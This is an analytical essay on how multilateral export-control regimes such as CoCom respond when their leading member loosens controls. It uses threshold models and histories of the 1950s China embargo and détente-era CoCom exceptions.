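# What happens to technology denial regimes when their leading member relaxes

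## What a technology denial regime is and why its leading member matters

In a technology denial regime, supplier countries withhold listed goods, software or know-how from a target. The best-known example is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept militarily useful technology from communist states between 1950 and 1994. Four later regimes still operate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) from 1985, the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms, and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses) from 1996. Since 2022, newer coalitions have withheld technology from Russia, and advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China.

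All of these are plurilateral, meaning that a limited group of countries agrees on them. They also have less legal force than their names suggest. CoCom never became a treaty but stayed a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review. The four current regimes are voluntary and nonbinding, according to *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, the auditor of Congress. A country that joins makes a political promise and then restricts exports through its own laws. The four regimes officially have no target country, but in practice they target whichever buyer the members suspect.

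Most such regimes have a leading member, the country that founded the regime or supplies most of its pressure, money or technology. Usually this is the United States, which a 2026 backgrounder from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described as a founding and, "until recently, leading" member of all four current regimes. People often expect a regime to collapse when its leading member relaxes the controls. Eight episodes between 1950 and 2026 offer evidence on whether it does and how the other members respond. Relaxation here means any loosening, whether through a shorter list, more licences, a new reading of an old rule, or inspectors who stop looking.

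### The working parts

The core of a regime is its control list, the items that members agree not to export to the target without permission. CoCom's lists included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Each member must write the list into national law before it takes effect there. GAO found that some members took as long as a year to do so. In the meantime, a buyer could buy from those members instead.

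An exception is permission for a sale, or class of sales, that the common rules forbid. For instance, a CoCom member could ask to sell a listed machine if it could show that the machine had lost its military significance or was unlikely to end up in military use.

Most regimes decide by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Russia belongs to three of the four current regimes and, SIPRI reports, has been vetoing new entries on their control lists. A single member can also stop the others from deleting an item. But the consensus rule protects the lists much better than it restrains exports. Under Wassenaar, each government decides for itself whether to license a listed item, so a member can sell one without the others' approval.

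A no-undercut rule is meant to close part of that gap. Each member promises not to make a sale that another member has refused, or at least to consult that member first. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) apply the rule to any export "essentially identical" to the refused one, meaning the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment of the same or similar specification, going to the same recipient. If Canada refuses to sell a company a fermentation vessel, Japan must consult Canada before licensing a similar vessel for that company, but may still allow the sale afterward.

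When GAO examined the regimes in 2002, the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime had no-undercut rules, but Wassenaar did not. It was hard to know whether members followed these rules, because they told each other about refusals but not approvals. A State Department official told the auditors that members were "self-policing". Members also did not report all their refusals. Depending on the regime, between 45 and 65 percent had never reported one, and the United States had failed to tell the Australia Group about 27. The chair of one regime thought a month's delay in reporting a refusal gave the buyer more than enough time to "shop around".

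Foreign availability is the target's ability to get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls. If a neutral country will sell the target equally good machine tools in quantity, the coalition's refusal to sell them denies it very little. *Foreign availability described*, a regulation of BIS, the US export-control agency, counts an item as available if a non-US source can supply one of comparable quality in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. The regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, also count an item as available if the target country produces it at home. A denial can therefore fail even if every coalition member keeps its word, because the target may learn to make the item itself.

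Backfill is when a member of the coalition, or a potential member, makes the sales that another supplier has given up. A speaker in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* (2026) gave a current example: Chinese toolmakers on an American blacklist cannot get US parts, but Europe and Japan can supply many of them instead.

One answer to backfill is extraterritorial control, a country's claim to license goods made or resold abroad because they contain its technology or were made with it. The main American instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in late 2026, would go further. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that allies with large chip industries would have 150 days to match American controls on China, and that Washington would restrict their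 toolmakers itself if they did not. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026). Extraterritorial control can hold a reluctant ally in line, but it also reduces the willingness to cooperate that a voluntary regime depends on.

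### Free riders and members who need assurance

Technology denial works only if nearly all capable suppliers refuse to sell. If one supplier can fill the whole order, its sale alone defeats the denial. Each supplier has a reason to sell, because the seller keeps all the profit while every member bears the harm.

Suppose five countries can each supply a machine to a target country. Selling it earns the seller 10, but once the target has it, each of the five loses security worth 6. The first seller gains a net 4, but the five countries together lose 20. If another country has already sold the machine, the security loss has already happened, so a further seller gains the full 10. Each country therefore sells regardless of what the others do, which is a free-rider problem.

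Now let the harm to each country be 15. A country that sells while the others abstain gains 10 and loses 15, so it prefers to abstain. But once another supplier has filled the order, abstaining no longer prevents the harm, and the country gains 10 by selling. It will therefore abstain as long as the others do, but it needs assurance that they are still abstaining.

Free riders and countries that need assurance respond differently when the leader relaxes. A free rider was already selling, or trying to, so the leader's return to the market mostly brings unwelcome competition. Backfill is most profitable when the leader abstains. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this point about the American chip controls of October 2022. Dutch and Japanese firms had seen little profit in developing tools to compete with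 the dominant American ones. With the Americans out of China, monopoly access to that market might have justified the expense, and China could have been "back up and running" in a year or two. Relaxation has the opposite effect on a country that needs assurance, because the leader's sales remove its reason to hold back.

Which kind of country a given ally is depends partly on the leader. Go back to the free rider, which gains 10 and suffers 6, and suppose that the leader punishes any sale with a penalty of 5. Selling alone now leaves it 1 behind, so it abstains. If others are selling, it nets 5 and joins them. A moderate penalty has turned a free rider into a country that abstains as long as the others do, and if the leader stops punishing, it turns back. (A penalty above 10 would hold it in every circumstance, but an ally may not tolerate one.)

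Something like this seems to happen in real coalitions. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (online 2011), the political scientist Lisa Martin argues that one state generally organises sanctions while the rest are tempted to free ride, and that the organiser wins their cooperation by linking sanctions to other issues, through threats or side payments. If so, the leading member is the largest abstainer and also induces some of the others to abstain.

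### Thresholds and cascades

In the numerical example above, a single seller was enough to change everyone's mind. Real suppliers differ: some governments stop withholding the technology as soon as the first competitor sells, while others hold out until they are nearly alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). An actor's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that actor does, and it marks the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks.

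Granovetter's illustration is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 people already rioting. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends with one rioter.

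Suppose a regime has five suppliers, A to E, and A is the leading member. A starts selling for its own reasons. B sells once one other member is selling, C once two are, D once three are and E once four are. The table lists the members selling in each round, first with these thresholds and then with C's raised from two to three.

| Round | C's threshold is two | C's threshold is three |
|---|---|---|
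| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B |

With the original thresholds, the result is a defection cascade, in which each member's loosening causes the next to loosen. If C's threshold is three, the cascade stops at two sellers, because C and D will each sell only after a third member does.

Let n(t) be the number of sellers in round t, and let F(n) be the number of members whose threshold is n or lower. Then n(t+1) = F(n(t)), and the number of sellers stops changing when F(n) = n. In the right-hand column, F(2) = 2, so two is a resting point. F(3) = 4, F(4) = 5 and F(5) = 5, so five is also a resting point. Suppose an election in D brings in a government that sells regardless of what the others do. There are now three sellers, which is enough for C to start selling, and C's sales are enough for E to follow. So even if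 a coalition survives its leader's defection, one more defection for unrelated reasons could lead every remaining member to sell.

Granovetter warned that one cannot safely infer what individuals in a crowd wanted from what the crowd did, and the same applies to suppliers. If all five end up selling, that does not mean all five were eager to, because B, C, D and E would have abstained for as long as A did.

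The example probably understates the importance of a leading member, because it counts every seller equally and the leader is often the largest supplier. If A's sales count as much as those of three ordinary members, C's raised threshold is met in the first round and the cascade runs to the end. Thresholds can also change, and the leader helps set them.

C's threshold would be higher if C made a product that A and B could not match, because C's refusal would still deny the target something. According to CSIS, the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 99 percent of the world market in 2019 for the machines that print circuit patterns onto chips, so American sales of other tools would not by themselves make Dutch restraint pointless. A short control list also helps because it keeps lost sales small, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that lists tend to grow and that the growth encourages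 defection. Compensation and a credible penalty both raise the threshold, as does a duty to consult before undercutting, which makes a sale slower and more embarrassing. C's threshold may also be higher because C fears the target more than A does.

The leader's willingness to bear costs also matters. According to CSIS, the United States imposed its 2022 chip controls before its allies had agreed to them, partly to prove that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. This fits the finding of Martin (1992), based on game theory, statistics and case studies, that the credibility of sanctions depends mainly on the involvement of international institutions and on the main sender's willingness to bear heavy costs. If so, a leader that begins to sell the restricted technology removes one of the two main sources of the regime's credibility.

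### How relaxation travels

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for governments responding to one another's choices. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, divide it into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They were writing about the spread of markets and democracy, but their categories apply fairly well to export controls.

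Competition puts pressure on followers through lost sales. A follower's firms complain when they see the leader's firms win orders that their own government forbids them to take. This pressure should be strongest where the products compete directly, and the follower can be expected to loosen controls on the same items as the leader.

When the leading member relaxes its own controls, it becomes less able to make its allies keep theirs. A government that sells a machine itself can hardly punish an ally for selling a similar one, and it may stop monitoring what its allies sell. Enforcement can also weaken without any change to the control lists. In March 2025, according to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed" its staff's dealings with foreign governments.

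A relaxation can also undermine the legitimacy of the controls. Allies accept losses for the sake of a shared security purpose. If the leader trades controls away for tariff concessions, those allies may conclude that the purpose was always commercial. SIPRI warns that US use of export controls as bargaining chips with China risks eroding the trust that cooperation needs. How much legitimacy is lost depends on both why the leader relaxed the controls and what it released.

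Once the leading member has obtained an exception to sell a computer to a civilian buyer, another member can cite that precedent when it asks to make a similar sale. Something similar happened in CoCom, where other members requested more exceptions as Washington requested more, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

Finally, other members learn from the leader's decisions. The leader usually has the best intelligence on the target, so when it relaxes, they may infer that the threat has faded. They will infer much less if they know that it relaxed because of a grain harvest or a chipmaker's lobbying.

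Not every relaxation erodes a regime, however. If the members jointly stop controlling items that the target can already buy elsewhere, they give up little and lose fewer sales, so they have less to resent. Relaxation is dangerous when the leader alone loosens controls on something the others are still forgoing sales to withhold.

### Who moved first

One serious alternative to the claim that regimes unravel because their leader relaxes is that followers leak first. Smaller suppliers free ride, the target gets what it wants, and the leader eventually loosens its controls because its own firms are losing business to no purpose. On this account, the leader's relaxation is a symptom of the unraveling. Leakage can also spread among followers without the leader's help. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the Japanese firm Toshiba sold forbidden milling machines to Soviet buyers after learning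 that French firms were selling similar equipment.

The other rival explanation is a common cause. Max Weber, in a passage quoted in *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024), imagined people in a street putting up their umbrellas as a shower begins, reacting to the rain and not to one another. Similarly, when relations with a target improve, every government may loosen its controls at about the same time, and each would have done so alone. Simmons and colleagues treat independent decisions as the null hypothesis. Supporting a theory of diffusion therefore requires showing that domestic conditions alone cannot predict when governments change course.

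The three explanations imply different sequences, so the first thing to establish in each episode is the order of moves.

| Explanation | Who loosens first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's relaxation spreads | The leading member | Others loosen afterwards, on similar items, and cite the leader's decision |
| Followers leak first | One or more followers | The leader protests, then loosens so that its own firms can compete |
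| A common cause moves everyone | No consistent order | Members loosen close together, after a visible change in the target or the threat |

A leader may also relax and find that nobody follows, which would count directly against the claim.

The order in which members relax their controls is good evidence of cause but can mislead. Governments work at different speeds, so if one member needs a year to change its regulations, members responding to the same cause will look like a leader and its followers. Leaks are often secret while relaxations tend to be public, which makes the leader appear to have moved first even when it did not. Allies can also act on expectations. A government that learns in January that Washington will loosen its controls in June has good reason to license its own exporters in March. The dates then suggest that the follower leaked first, although it was responding to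 the leader's plans. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the reasons officials gave at the time and which items each country released.

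## The Western embargo on China, 1950 to 1957

The first serious breach of CoCom's controls came from allies of the United States, its leading member. After the Korean War, the United States refused all trade with China and wanted its allies to keep stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra controls in May 1957, and other allies soon did the same. The United States kept its own embargo for another fourteen years.

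### A secret committee and American aid

CoCom grew out of postwar talks among the United States, Britain and France. According to a review of allied attitudes for the CFEP, President Eisenhower's council on foreign economic policy, Britain took the lead from 1949 in getting Western Europe to agree on common controls. The committee began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By 1953 it had fifteen, including Canada, West Germany and Japan.

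The members probably never put their gentlemen's agreement in writing, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Every member had to approve each licensing rule. They sorted industrial goods into three lists: goods they could sell to the Soviet bloc only by exception, goods they could sell in limited quantities, and goods whose sale they only had to monitor and report. Secrecy made membership easier, because opposition at home or conflicts with national law might have forced some governments to leave if the committee had worked in public.

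Most of the early pressure to join and comply came from American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's entire trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to communist states. The president could continue the aid if he found that ending it would harm American security, and no president ever cut off a country's aid under the act. Washington made such findings easier by agreeing to exceptions in CoCom, since the committee's approval of a sale gave the president grounds for continuing aid. In its early years, the procedure that later let embargoed goods through to China was partly a way to avoid punishing allies.

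By 1955 American aid had fallen to $2.0 billion, less than Western Europe's $2.5 billion of trade with the East. Britain issued its first ultimatum over China that December. The timing suggests that the fall in aid may have made Britain more willing to do so, but Britain still depended on Washington in other ways, as the Suez crisis later showed.

### A longer list for China

CoCom's members extended their controls to China and North Korea after the Korean War began in June 1950. After Chinese troops entered the war, the United States imposed a complete embargo on China in December, and in May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended that all countries withhold strategic goods. The United States wanted a separate organization for the Far East. Canada, France and Britain objected, and the compromise in 1952 was a China Committee (CHINCOM) within CoCom, according to Richard Gray's *Cold War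 Lessons for a Constrained America*. Japan, which had just regained its independence, also promised the United States that it would follow the stricter American embargoes.

CHINCOM barred its members from selling China about 207 items that they could sell to the Soviet bloc. Officials called this gap the "China differential". Britain had originally proposed the extra items, according to *Anglo-American Tensions Over the Chinese Offshore Islands, 1954-1958* (Steele, 1991), a doctoral thesis based on British and American archives.

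For the Soviet bloc list, members chose a few items from each industrial category because of their military use or advanced technology, while the China list covered much of ordinary industry. Gordon Gray's *Letter From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs* names some of the goods that the Soviet bloc could buy but China could not: small and medium electric-power equipment, all but the largest machine tools, cargo ships, crude petroleum, and construction machinery. That breadth made sense while Chinese soldiers were fighting UN forces, but the armistice of July 1953 removed the reason for it.

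A year later CoCom shortened the Soviet list. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives an estimate, compiled from published national lists and interviews, of how many items CoCom embargoed:

| Date | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |

Washington agreed to the 1954 cut, as the unanimity rule required, despite much opposition in Congress. But the members left the China list unchanged, so goods that came off the Soviet list joined the differential. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*, listed a large increase in the differential among the results. By relaxing the Soviet controls, the leading member had therefore weakened the case for the China controls, which it cared about more.

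The difficulty was easy to explain to voters. A British firm could now sell a medium-sized generator to Moscow but not to Shanghai, and Moscow could send it on by rail. The Chinese paid more and waited longer, but they got the generator. This indirect trade also divided the allies. A Japanese ambassador complained to an American diplomat that West European firms were selling China goods such as galvanized sheets through the Soviet bloc, a route practically closed to Japan. Johnson reported the complaint to Washington in *Telegram 1244 from Geneva*.

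The governments also disagreed about strategy. British officials hoped that Western trade would make China less dependent on Moscow, while most of Eisenhower's advisers expected hardship to strain the Sino-Soviet alliance. British ministers had also come to assume that a major war would be thermonuclear and very short, so they saw little point in stopping an enemy from stockpiling strategic goods.

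### Erosion by exception

For a while, Chinese behavior kept the allies in line with American policy. In late 1954, the shelling of islands off the Chinese coast and Beijing's conviction of captured American airmen for espionage ended plans for talks on the differential. When tension eased in 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made a new argument for waiting, that the allies should not give up a bargaining counter while American and Chinese ambassadors were meeting in Geneva.

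British ministers said that if the Geneva talks had produced nothing by the new year, Britain would act alone and reduce its controls on trade with China to the level it applied to the Soviet Union. Dulles replied that unilateral action would bring "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure". Gordon Gray, at the Pentagon, feared that a soft answer would persuade the other allies that Washington was not serious. He noted that only Britain had made such a threat, although some of the other allies needed the China trade more. He nevertheless advised against warning the British that aid might be cut, because they generally reacted badly to such warnings.

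Britain backed down in return for a promise, made in Washington in early 1956, that the differential would shrink gradually, but little happened. *Summary Report and Recommendations* (1956), an American interagency paper from that March, shows how far apart the parties were. Britain wanted the differential eliminated within a year. Japan had submitted a list of about 130 items for release. State, Commerce and the aid agencies would concede 73 items and natural rubber, and the Defense Department wanted to offer less.

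That month the British Cabinet decided to sell China some embargoed tractors. Dulles feared a fight in Congress over any formal change, so he proposed to leave the list as it was and, in the words of the National Security Council's record, "continue to wink at the exceptions our allies make". Britain accepted in May. The allies could now sell more, and the administration could deny that it had softened its policy on China.

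The mechanics made this easy. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) describes two procedures. For the more sensitive goods a member had to consult the others first and justify the sale by what it would get in return. For the special China items it only had to notify them afterward, and members used this second route most freely in late 1956. Kalijarvi's figures for exceptions, set beside the CIA's figures for trade, show how much of the embargo was left:

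| Year | Exceptions for China | China's recorded imports from CHINCOM members | Exceptions as a share of those imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | $3 million | $80 million | 4% |
| 1955 | $10 million | $110 million | 9% |
| 1956 | over $79 million | $202 million | 39% |

The true shares were probably lower, because the CIA believed members also supplied most of China's unrecorded imports, worth $50 million to $76 million a year. Even so, exceptions had grown about eightfold in a single year while the control list stayed the same, so the list alone did not show most of the regime's erosion.

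Members still used some judgment about what to license. Britain refused to license diesel engines because China could have put them in vessels for an attack on the offshore islands. It did license Land Rovers, despite vehement American objections, though fewer than the exporter wanted. In the autumn of 1956 Washington asked for restraint, and Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd advised the Cabinet to avoid a quarrel because Britain was planning to intervene at Suez and might need American help to buy oil. The Cabinet agreed not to accelerate its use of exceptions, which shows that dependence on the leading member could still slow a follower down even after most of the aid had ended.

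### The break

After the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956, the British saw no reason to go on treating Moscow better than Beijing, so they wanted to shorten the China embargo list. The invasion made the Americans want to lengthen the Soviet list instead.

In March 1957 Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the new prime minister, met in Bermuda. Their foreign ministers reached a quiet understanding that if Washington made concessions on trade, London would be more helpful in keeping Communist China out of the United Nations. In April the Americans offered to cut the differential to 50 items, freeing about three-quarters of it by item count, in exchange for tighter rules on exceptions. A French diplomat asked whether the United States would revise its own controls to match. Kalijarvi told him that they would stay as they were, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*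 of 17 April 1957. Washington was asking its partners to restrict 50 items while restricting far more itself, so nobody could accuse it of profiting from their abstention.

Talks opened in Paris on 7 May. France proposed to phase out the whole differential within six months to a year, then withdrew the plan under heavy American pressure. Britain, which had hoped to shelter behind the French, had to take the lead. *Trade with China* (1957), a report in the newspaper The Press, predicted that all the other members would side with Britain and that America would be "out on her own". According to the CIA, however, the United States and a majority of the fifteen members supported a compromise that a small group of delegates put forward on 21 May. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, while Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

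Under a unanimity rule, that majority could not adopt a new list, and Washington could veto changes to the old one but could not make Britain obey it. On 24 May, Britain made a last offer to replace the China list with quotas, some of them set at zero for goods that mattered to the Americans but not to British trade. Douglas Dillon of the State Department told Dulles that it added up to "no dice". Britain informed the committee of its decision on 27 May, and Lloyd announced it in Parliament on 30 May. Officials immediately began licensing exports to China on Soviet-bloc terms, without waiting for the amended regulations, according to Hansard (1957), the parliamentary record.

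By then Washington mostly wanted to limit the damage. Dillon had explained to the British ambassador, Harold Caccia, that parts of the Battle Act left the president some discretion, and that announcing that Britain could "no longer cooperate" would make it harder to restrain Congress. Caccia had already told London, correctly, that the harm to relations would not be excessive. The United States imposed no penalty. Britain announced on the same day that it was not pressing for Beijing to take China's seat at the UN.

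Other countries "quickly followed Britain's lead", according to *Japan's Postwar Economy*. Japan did so in July, freeing 272 items.

Japan had more to gain than any other country from ending the differential. According to the American interagency paper, this would raise Japan's total exports by about 3 percent and bring no other country a significant benefit. China was also withholding coal and iron ore to make Tokyo break ranks. Yet Japan had told Washington in 1956 that it would not insist on abolishing the whole differential for the time being, and Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi went to the United States in mid-1957 to seek approval before acting. In the threshold model, Japan had a strong wish to sell but a high threshold, probably because it depended so heavily on American goodwill. Britain's move showed that a country could defect without being punished.

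The end of the Korean War gave all the allies a reason to relax the embargo, and pressure to do so rose in several allied countries at once, as the common-cause explanation predicts. But nearly four years passed after the armistice before Britain broke with American policy. American pressure and periodic crises explain much of the delay, and Britain's willingness to go first helps explain when the delay ended.

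### Small gains and a shorter common list

On 17 June 1957 the CIA estimated what China would gain from a relaxation of the embargo. China's recorded imports from the non-communist world had been $408 million in 1956.

| Change | Estimated annual gain to China |
|---|---|
| Allies lower their controls to the Soviet level | $35 million |
| Allies also let their ships carry refined petroleum to China | up to $30 million |
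| China drops its own restrictions on trade with Japan | up to $50 million |
| The United States also lowers its controls to the Soviet level | $75 million |

China's first gain came from cheaper transport and from no longer paying middlemen a premium. The CIA did not expect China to obtain many goods it could not already get indirectly. British ministers did not expect much either, and a year later one told Parliament that exports of the formerly embargoed goods had not increased (Hansard, 1958).

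This makes the British decision hard to explain by profit alone. The CIA attributed the pressure largely to trading interests, while the interagency paper attributed it to domestic politics. Both explanations can be right if firms hoped to gain more than officials expected and ministers had to answer to the firms. Macmillan's government also faced constant questions in Parliament about why it was enforcing an American policy it did not believe in. An offer to keep 50 items did not answer those questions, because any differential would have looked like obedience to Washington.

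CoCom survived partly because Britain undertook to go on applying the Soviet list to China, and all the members had already accepted that list. The defections therefore left the members with a shorter common list. The British and American governments publicly stressed the controls that remained, and Eisenhower, who had long doubted that anyone could block trade permanently, said that he saw no merit in the differential. In 1958 the members, including the United States, cut the common list again, to 118 items, which brought it closer to what the allies themselves thought worth withholding.

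The United States could also keep its full embargo without allied help. As early as January 1955 the CIA's *Controls on Trade with Communist China* had considered an arrangement in which the allies relaxed their controls and Washington did not. By 1957 China could buy almost anything that America made from other countries' suppliers. The American embargo mainly deprived China of customers, since Americans had bought $150 million of Chinese handicrafts and raw materials in 1950. The CIA put the continuing loss at about $50 million a year in sales and $25 million in remittances from Chinese living in America. Allied exports to China could not make up for either loss, so the American embargo still served a purpose after the allies relaxed theirs.

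Some American officials had wanted to relax the embargo anyway. A policy paper in the State Department's files argued that the allies would seek more trade with China whatever Washington did, and that lowering American controls to the common level might improve unity. In September 1957 Clarence Randall, the head of the CFEP, suggested loosening the embargo, but Dulles dismissed the suggestion. American trade with China did not resume until President Nixon's opening to Beijing in the early 1970s, so this case does not fit a pattern in which followers weaken the controls first and the leader soon relaxes its own to protect its firms.

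## CoCom during détente, 1969 to 1979

The United States relaxed its controls on exports to communist countries in the 1970s, and CoCom's other members sold more embargoed technology in the same years. The episode is the Cold War's most direct test of whether a leader's relaxation spreads, and the result is mixed. Washington became the largest source of requests to sell embargoed goods, but it also remained the member most likely to block other members' requests. Its allies had been asking for looser rules since before it relaxed its own controls.

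### Coming down to the common level

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, American controls still went far beyond CoCom's. The Export Administration Act of that year began to narrow the gap. In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Marks attributes the act to pressure from American businesses and to Nixon's wish for détente, an easing of tension with Moscow.

According to the historian Frank Cain, much of the American list had no counterpart in CoCom. By the winter of 1971 to 1972, officials had removed 1,700 items from it, leaving 963. CoCom controlled 489 of these. The other 474 were goods of little security interest that communist countries already made or could buy from other CoCom members. The Commerce Department wanted to drop them, but the Defense Department resisted.

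Such cuts gave allied firms a new competitor, but they released nothing that the allies were withholding. The allies had been trading at the lower level of control for years, and the United States was catching up with them. American sales of goods on the common list, which required exceptions, were a greater danger to the regime.

### How an exception passed through CoCom

A French firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish factory first applied to the French government. If the government supported the sale, its delegation in Paris asked the committee for a one-time exemption. Very small sales could skip this step. Irwin's *Study of the COCOM System*, a draft memorandum to Nixon, gives the cut-off for new exports at the end of 1972 as $500.

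The other delegations sent the request home for review. In Washington, officials from State, Defense, Commerce and other departments examined it with advice from the CIA. They considered how advanced the computer was, who would use it and for what, and whether the buyer could get a similar one outside CoCom. If they disagreed, the case went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. Each government then recommended full approval, partial approval or denial. The delegates met weekly to consider requests, and approval had to be unanimous.

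CoCom's rules called for a decision on each request within 18 days. If the committee reached none, it rescheduled the case for two weeks later, and after that the requesting government could allow extensions a week at a time. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment. Government auditors who examined 76 requests from 1977 found that some American officials did not know the deadlines existed and that American delegates in Paris often could not explain the delays.

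A firm that wanted to resell American goods or technology also needed a re-export licence from the US Commerce Department. French companies suspected that Washington used the wait for these licences to help their American competitors. But American exporters also had to go through CoCom, which added an average of 40 days to most of their cases.

If the committee rejected a sale, a government could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official counted only about 12 such exceptions in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee, either by deciding that a sale needed no approval or by settling it directly with other governments. Britain did this when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. The count of exceptions therefore omits some of the most sensitive sales.

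### Who asked and who refused

OTA's figures show a large increase in the value of the exceptions that CoCom approved:

| Year | Approved exceptions (current dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1967 | $11 million |
| 1969 | $19 million |
| 1970 | $62 million |
| 1972 | $124 million |
| 1975 | $185 million |
| 1977 | $214 million |

The value rose about nineteenfold in ten years, or roughly elevenfold after inflation. Trade between the blocs was also growing, so part of the increase would have happened even if every government had stayed just as strict.

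Meanwhile the embargo list shrank only from 156 items in September 1969 to 149 in March 1976. As in the 1950s, the item count is a poor guide to how much the members were withholding. Each item was a technical description, and members could release many products from the embargo by changing the performance limits within it. In early 1973 the Defense Department complained that "a sharp reduction has just been made", although the count had fallen only from 156 to 151.

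The number of exceptions is also hard to interpret. CoCom approved about 500 a year from 1971 to 1973, then 1,243 in 1974 and 1,646 in 1975. The total fell to 884 in 1976, the year of a new list, possibly because goods that had needed exceptions no longer did. If so, a fall in exceptions can indicate further relaxation. Many requests were also trivial; in a sample Irwin cited, 28 percent were for sales worth less than $2,000.

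Because approval had to be unanimous, the United States consented to every one of these exceptions. The totals show what all the members jointly allowed. To see who was asking, one has to separate American exceptions from the rest:

| Period | Approved exceptions | American exceptions | American share by number | American share by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 4,423 | 2,178 | 49% | not published |
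| 1976 | 884 | 432 | 49% | 44% |
| 1977 | 836 | 358 | 43% | 26% |
| 1978 | 1,035 | 500 | 48% | not published |

(OTA also gives a total of 886 for 1977, but only 836 is consistent with its count of all requests that year.)

The United States made about two-fifths of all requests but received about half of the approvals, because its requests succeeded more often. In 1976 the committee approved 95 percent of American requests within the year, against 75 percent of those from other members. OTA concluded that the United States generated about half of all requests, but that was its share of approvals.

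By value, the American share was much smaller in 1977. The average American exception that year was worth about $154,000 and the average allied one about $332,000. From 1976 to 1977, the value of American exceptions fell from $71 million to $55 million, while the value of the other members' exceptions rose from $91 million to $159 million. Two years are too few to establish a trend, since a few large computers could change the result.

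CoCom turned down only 31 of the 1,087 requests it considered in 1977. None of the 31 was American, and the United States objected to 30 of them.

The allies failed to sell even more than this suggests. In 1976, governments other than the United States withdrew 29 requests worth about $186 million, more than the $162 million that the committee approved for all members. OTA does not explain the withdrawals, but some governments may have expected an American veto. The United States obtained more exceptions than any other member and also made nearly all the refusals.

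### Computers for China

The order of moves is clearer for China, because diplomatic archives record who proposed what. CoCom had dropped its extra controls on China after Britain broke with them in 1957. According to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025), it introduced a second China differential in 1969. Members simplified licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but withheld this from China to hinder its nuclear weapons program.

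Pressure from the allies began before Nixon took office. In October 1968 Japan told the State Department that it would not accept tighter controls on computer exports to China. The American delegation replied in CoCom that "no computers as defined by the Coordinating Committee should be exported there". In November, Britain proposed freeing computers that were not intended for weapons or space exploration, and the Americans objected again. Both allies were building computer industries that needed foreign customers.

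Nixon's main reason for relaxing trade with China was diplomatic, but he also wanted to placate the allies. The State Department had reported in April 1969 that easing American controls to CoCom's level would let American firms compete for the Chinese market and would remove a source of friction with Japan and Britain. On 14 April 1971 Nixon ended the total embargo that the United States had kept since 1950. In June he published a list of 47 categories of goods that Americans could sell to China, and his administration began to consider exports of computers, aircraft and other possibly strategic goods case by case.

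Britain immediately asked for an American licence to sell China gas turbines, which John Brown Engineering made in Scotland using know-how and components from General Electric. The Commerce Department promised an answer within two weeks, half the usual time, and the company signed a £3.5 million contract that December. Britain already wanted to make the sale and needed only American permission, so American relaxation spread here through extraterritorial control rather than by example.

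Also in December 1971, Japan proposed that CoCom abolish its China Committee, which still existed on paper. Canada supported this as a first step toward ending the second differential, and all the members agreed in January 1972. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 special China items, leaving only computers.

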